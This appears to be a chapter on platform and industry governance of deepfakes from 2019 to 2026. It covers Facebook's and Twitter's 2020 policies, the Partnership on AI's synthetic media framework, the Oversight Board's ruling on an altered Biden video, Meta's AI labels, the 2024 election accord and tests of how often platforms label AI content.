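In July 2019 Representative Adam Schiff asked Facebook, Twitter and Google for their deepfake policies ahead of the 2020 elections, according to GigaLaw's *Intelligence Committee Chairman Probes 'Deepfake' Images, Videos*. On 2 October, the day before California's governor signed the state's two deepfake laws, Senators Mark Warner and Marco Rubio wrote to 11 companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, about deepfakes.

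*Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes* (2019), from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the senators' seven questions to companies and their reasons for asking. The senators acknowledged the harm to people whom deepfakes portray falsely, but saw "an especially grave threat to the public's trust" in recordings. They asked whether each company could detect fabricated media, archive it for researchers and keep its algorithms from promoting it. They also asked how it would judge a victim's claim that a recording was misleading or fabricated, and how it would notify other potential victims, but none of their questions mentioned consent.

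WITNESS, the human rights organisation behind the slogan "prepare, don't panic", was also lobbying the companies. WITNESS (2019) described closed-door meetings with platforms and with Congress. WITNESS (2020) reported that Facebook asked the organisation for comments while drafting its policy that winter.

### Facebook's test and Twitter's test

Facebook announced its policy in the first week of January 2020, just before another House hearing on online deception. In the wording later published by Meta (2020), as the company is now called, Facebook would remove a video only if all of these conditions held:

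- someone had edited or synthesised it, beyond adjusting its clarity or quality, in ways that an average person would not notice;
- it would probably mislead an average person into believing that its subject had said words they did not say;
- AI or machine learning had merged, replaced or superimposed content to make a video that appears authentic.

The policy exempted parody and satire, as well as edits that only left out words or changed their order.

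Twitter announced its rule on 4 February 2020 and began enforcing it on 5 March. Two of its managers, Roth and Achuthan, explained that staff would consider three questions:

- Has someone significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated the media, for example by changing its timing or dubbing new sound over it?
- Did the person posting it do so deceptively, for example by claiming that it showed reality?
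- Is it likely to affect public safety or cause serious harm, such as violence, stalking or voter suppression?

If the answer to all three questions was yes, Twitter could remove the post. Otherwise it could label it, warn people before they shared it, or show it to fewer users.

Facebook's test therefore depended on how someone had made the video, while Twitter's depended on how someone had used it. The difference shows in three cases from earlier sections, although two of them happened after 2020:

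| Case | Facebook, January 2020 | Twitter, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The slowed video of Nancy Pelosi, posted as proof that she was drunk | Stays up, because the maker used no AI and she did say the words | Probably gets a label, because the maker changed its timing |
| The clone of Joe Biden's voice telling Democrats not to vote in a primary, posted as a sound file | Falls outside the policy, which covered only video, though Facebook had a separate rule on voter interference | Probably comes down, because Twitter listed voter suppression as a harm |
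| Christopher Kohls's mock advertisement with Kamala Harris's cloned voice | Stays up if reviewers accept that it is satire | Depends on the post: safe if it says "parody", open to a label if it does not |

In July 2024 Elon Musk, who by then owned the platform, reposted the Kohls video without saying it was a parody. Under the 2020 test, the same clip could be harmless in Kohls's post and deceptive in Musk's, whereas a rule based on how the video was made would treat both posts the same.

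A clip tested both policies in March 2020. Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, posted part of a Biden speech that cut him off mid-sentence, so that Biden seemed to say Americans could only re-elect Donald Trump. Twitter applied its "manipulated media" label for the first time. Facebook's policy did not cover the clip, because the edit used no AI and only left out words. Facebook added a warning only after one of its outside fact-checkers rated the clip partly false.

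Critics noticed this gap from the start. EPIC's *Facebook Announces Deepfakes Ban* (2020) pointed out that the policy allowed simpler forms of manipulation, and that most deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, which the new rule did not address. WITNESS found "obvious gaps" in the policy even though Facebook had consulted it. WITNESS's advice had changed little in how the policy treated cheap fakes, which the group calls "shallowfakes".

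Twitter's rule met this objection, but Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020) predicted that it would disappoint politicians such as Biden and Pelosi, because Twitter would label a great deal and remove very little. The rule matched the responses to Twitter's consultation, which drew more than 6,500. Nearly nine in ten favoured warning labels, while only 55 percent of American respondents accepted removing all misleading altered media. People who answer a company's survey about its rules are probably not typical users, but these respondents clearly preferred labels to removal.

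Facebook's rule did not require reviewers to predict harm, so it was easier to apply consistently, but it left out most of the misleading political videos of the time. Twitter's staff had to read the text around each post and guess its consequences, which they could do for only a small share of posts.

### The Partnership on AI

Companies and campaigners also tried to write common rules. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded in 2016. It now has more than 120 members, most of them civil society organisations, but the companies provide much of its funding. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying membership had not changed how the companies behaved.

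Sam Gregory of WITNESS began co-chairing one of the partnership's working groups in November 2018. WITNESS (2023) says it was part of the work on synthetic media "from the start" and brought in concerns from workshops in Brazil, Africa and Southeast Asia. These campaigners' influence on the resulting text is among the best documented in the history of deepfake rules.

Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) sets out voluntary practices for tool builders, content creators, and distributors such as broadcasters and social media platforms. It lists 14 harms, including fraud, election deception, blackmail and non-consensual sexual content, so it doesn't define the problem as any one of them. It leaves aside copyright and the future of work, which were performers' main concerns.

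The practices are based on disclosure and consent, but responsibility for consent varies. Creators should explain how they obtained consent, except for reasonable artistic or satirical work. Broadcasters should make sure that the people shown have agreed. Social media platforms, which host most deepfakes, have no duty to check for consent, but they should look for harmful synthetic media and label it, show it to fewer people or remove it.

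The framework also separates labels that viewers can see from signals hidden in a file. The EU's AI Act later made a similar division between deployers, who label content, and providers, who mark it. The framework may not have influenced the Act, because the study that the European Parliament commissioned in 2021 had already suggested that toolmakers build in labelling.

Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch: Adobe, the BBC, Canada's public broadcaster CBC, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, and the synthetic media companies Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Twitter, Google and Facebook's owner Meta were absent, though Google and Meta joined later. The partnership does not audit its supporters, whose only firm obligation is to write a yearly case study on how they use the framework.

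### What the participants thought the harm was

For *Regulating Reality* (2025), Claire Leibowicz interviewed 23 people about governing synthetic media. Thirteen came from organisations that had worked on the framework or on an earlier competition to build deepfake detectors: seven from industry, three from the media and three from civil society. The other ten were European and North American policymakers.

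Most interviewees described the main harm as misrepresentation or impersonation. A media executive said there was "nothing inherently wrong with synthetic media" and gave films about starship battles as an example. One industry interviewee saw the problem as a loss of control over one's own likeness and over knowledge of where content comes from. Ten interviewees thought the technology did more harm than good, four thought the opposite, and eight found the question too complicated or unhelpful.

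The emphasis on misrepresentation comes partly from the question Leibowicz set out to study, which was how to help audiences understand what they see. That question leads naturally to deception, and a sexual deepfake that everyone knows is fake hardly fits it. Leibowicz acknowledges that she works for the partnership and led both of the projects she studied. Her interviewees still criticised them. One policymaker said that "voluntary commitments are all bogus", and an industry participant said that such commitments do not motivate companies to act.

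Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), in *From Principles to Practices*, analysed the first eleven case studies, which came from the ten launch supporters and the partnership itself. The most useful are those in which an organisation had to make a difficult decision:

- The BBC used AI to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, and told viewers so in the narration and in captions. The CBC considered a similar technique to protect a source and rejected it, partly because it thought audiences were not ready.
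- D-ID animated pictures of women killed in domestic violence. It asked their families for permission and let them help to write the scripts.
- OpenAI stopped its image generator from depicting public figures such as Barack Obama. Leibowicz and Cardona noted that this also prevents satire, and wanted the company to explain how it had weighed the risks.

TikTok and Bumble reported that they could label or detect far more if toolmakers put a standard signal in every file. This is good evidence for the EU's later decision to place a duty on providers, because it comes from companies that would otherwise have to find the fakes themselves. The case studies are weaker evidence of good behaviour, since each organisation chose its own subject and wrote its own account.

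The supporters changed their views on labels as they used them. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025), a study of cases from 18 organisations, recommended replacing yes-or-no AI labels with information about who made something and how. It also advised creators to seek consent before using a real person's likeness, even if the pictures are already public.

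Some platforms have acted on the idea that people should control their own likeness. Since June 2024, YouTube has let people ask it to remove AI content that imitates their face or voice. When reviewing a request, it considers whether the content is a parody and whether the person is a public figure. In October 2025, it began offering some video makers a tool that searches the site for copies of their face. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, these measures do not create anything that a person can sell, and they already work for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

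EU DisinfoLab (2023), a Brussels non-profit that studies disinformation, compared the rules of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It found that the platforms defined manipulated media differently and that only Facebook and TikTok referred directly to AI in their disinformation rules.

### The Oversight Board and the Biden video

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts that Meta created to review its decisions about posts. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations do not. On 5 February 2024, the board decided a case about a seven-second video of President Biden.

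The original footage, from October 2022, shows Biden and his adult granddaughter after they voted. She shows him where to put an "I Voted" sticker, and he places it above her chest and kisses her on the cheek. Someone looped the moment of contact so that he appears to touch her repeatedly, and a Facebook user posted the result in May 2023 with a caption calling him a paedophile. The post had about 30 views, though other copies had spread widely.

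In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the post could stay up. Meta's policy covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. This video was edited without AI and showed Biden doing something he had not done. The edit was also obvious. A minority of members wanted Meta to remove the post because it presented false evidence of a serious crime.

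The Board used the case to criticise the whole policy as "incoherent". It made three objections to the limits that Facebook had chosen in 2020:

- Sound recordings can mislead as well as video can, and may contain fewer clues that they are false.
- A fake of someone doing something can be as harmful as a fake of someone speaking.
- Edits made without AI were more common and not necessarily less misleading.

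Meta explained that in 2020 it had considered videos of speech the most misleading kind of manipulated media and the easiest to detect reliably. The Oversight Board doubted that this was still true. The fake recording of Michal Šimečka in Slovakia four months earlier supports that doubt, because it was audio and the policy did not cover audio. In a Board press release, co-chair Michael McConnell called this perhaps the most worrying gap.

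The Board also questioned whether deception alone justified removing content. Under the human rights standards it applies, Meta would have to name a further harm, such as interference with the right to vote. The Board therefore recommended that Meta label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. It advised leaving photographs out for now, because labelling only some of them could make the rest look trustworthy.

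### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta replied on 5 April 2024 that it would carry out all three recommendations. Meta says in *Altered Video of President Biden* that it had consulted more than 120 organisations and experts in 34 countries and surveyed over 23,000 people in 13. Of those surveyed, 82 percent favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say. Meta began adding "Made with AI" labels in May and planned to stop removing videos under the 2020 policy from July.

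Meta overstated its compliance when it said it had followed the Board's advice in full. The Board had objected to a rule that depended on whether AI was used, and the "Made with AI" label that replaced it had the same limit, so the looped Biden video would not have received one. Meta did, however, reserve a more prominent label for any digitally altered content with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, whatever the method. Whether a cheap fake gets a label therefore depends on staff noticing it and judging it important. Meta also labelled photographs, which the Board had advised against for the time being.

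EU DisinfoLab (2024) thought the change might be a step backward, because Meta's other rules may not cover every harm from AI content. A convincing video of a candidate confessing to a crime could now stay up with a label. The Board's argument for labels holds only if labels undo the harm, and Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment gives reason to doubt that they do. Meta also relied on fact-checkers to catch false AI content, but in January 2025 it announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

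Photographers were the first to complain about Meta's new labels. Meta looked for technical signals that editing software leaves in a file, which did not distinguish a small correction from an invented scene. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites tests by the photography site PetaPixel in which removing a tiny speck with an AI tool in Photoshop triggered the label.

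On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". Users who tapped it saw only a general description of generative AI, not what had been done to that picture. In September Meta moved the label into a menu for images that had only been edited with AI. This addressed photographers' objections, but adding a pistol to a real photograph also counts as an edit, so viewers may have to open a menu to learn that AI was used.

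Labels that identify a technique cause difficulty because viewers care about misrepresentation, as Leibowicz's interviewees said. Google's own case study reached a similar conclusion. Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure* reports that a label showing only whether something is AI can make it harder for users to judge what to trust.

### The 2024 election accord

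On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The accord covered convincing AI fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about when, where and how to vote. It thus treated deepfakes as a threat to elections and shared Facebook's old focus on AI, which the Oversight Board had criticised eleven days earlier.

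The signatories promised to develop ways of tracing AI content, to look for and respond to deceptive fakes on their services, and to tell the public what they were doing. They did not promise to remove anything. The accord had no targets, deadlines or outside checks, and the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, made this its main criticism when it reviewed the results in early 2025.

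Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content had made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and the figure covers only posts that fact-checkers chose to examine. Independent counts from 2024 also found few deceptive fakes, but nobody can tell how much of that was due to the accord.

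### How often platforms label AI content

Several organisations tested the labels in 2025 by posting AI content themselves or by examining what was already online:

| Who tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Examined AI content in search results on TikTok and Instagram | About half had a label on TikTok, and about a quarter on Instagram |
| Indicator, a publication about online deception | Posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | The platforms correctly labelled about 30 percent |
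| The Washington Post | Uploaded one AI video with a signed record of its origin to eight platforms | Only YouTube told viewers, and only in the video's description |

The percentages are not directly comparable. AI Forensics could count only content its researchers recognised as AI, and many of the labels on that content came from users who declared it themselves. Indicator posted only content it knew was AI-generated and did not declare it, so its result measures the platforms' own detection. The Post used a single video, but that video carried the kind of record that the companies had spent years promoting.

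Indicator also found that Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own tools. Those companies could read their own signals, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse. The failures are easier to explain by the companies' priorities, because a missing label has almost no consequences for a platform, whereas a wrong one brings complaints like those from photographers.

The platforms' rules still leave room for such failures. According to Meta's help page in spring 2026, users must label realistic video and audio that was digitally created or altered, with or without AI, but they don't have to label images. The page also says that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it. If platforms label only about 30 percent of AI content, viewers have little reason to trust a picture more because it has no label. All three tests took place before the AI Act required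 toolmakers to mark their output, so they measure what companies did when labelling was mostly voluntary.
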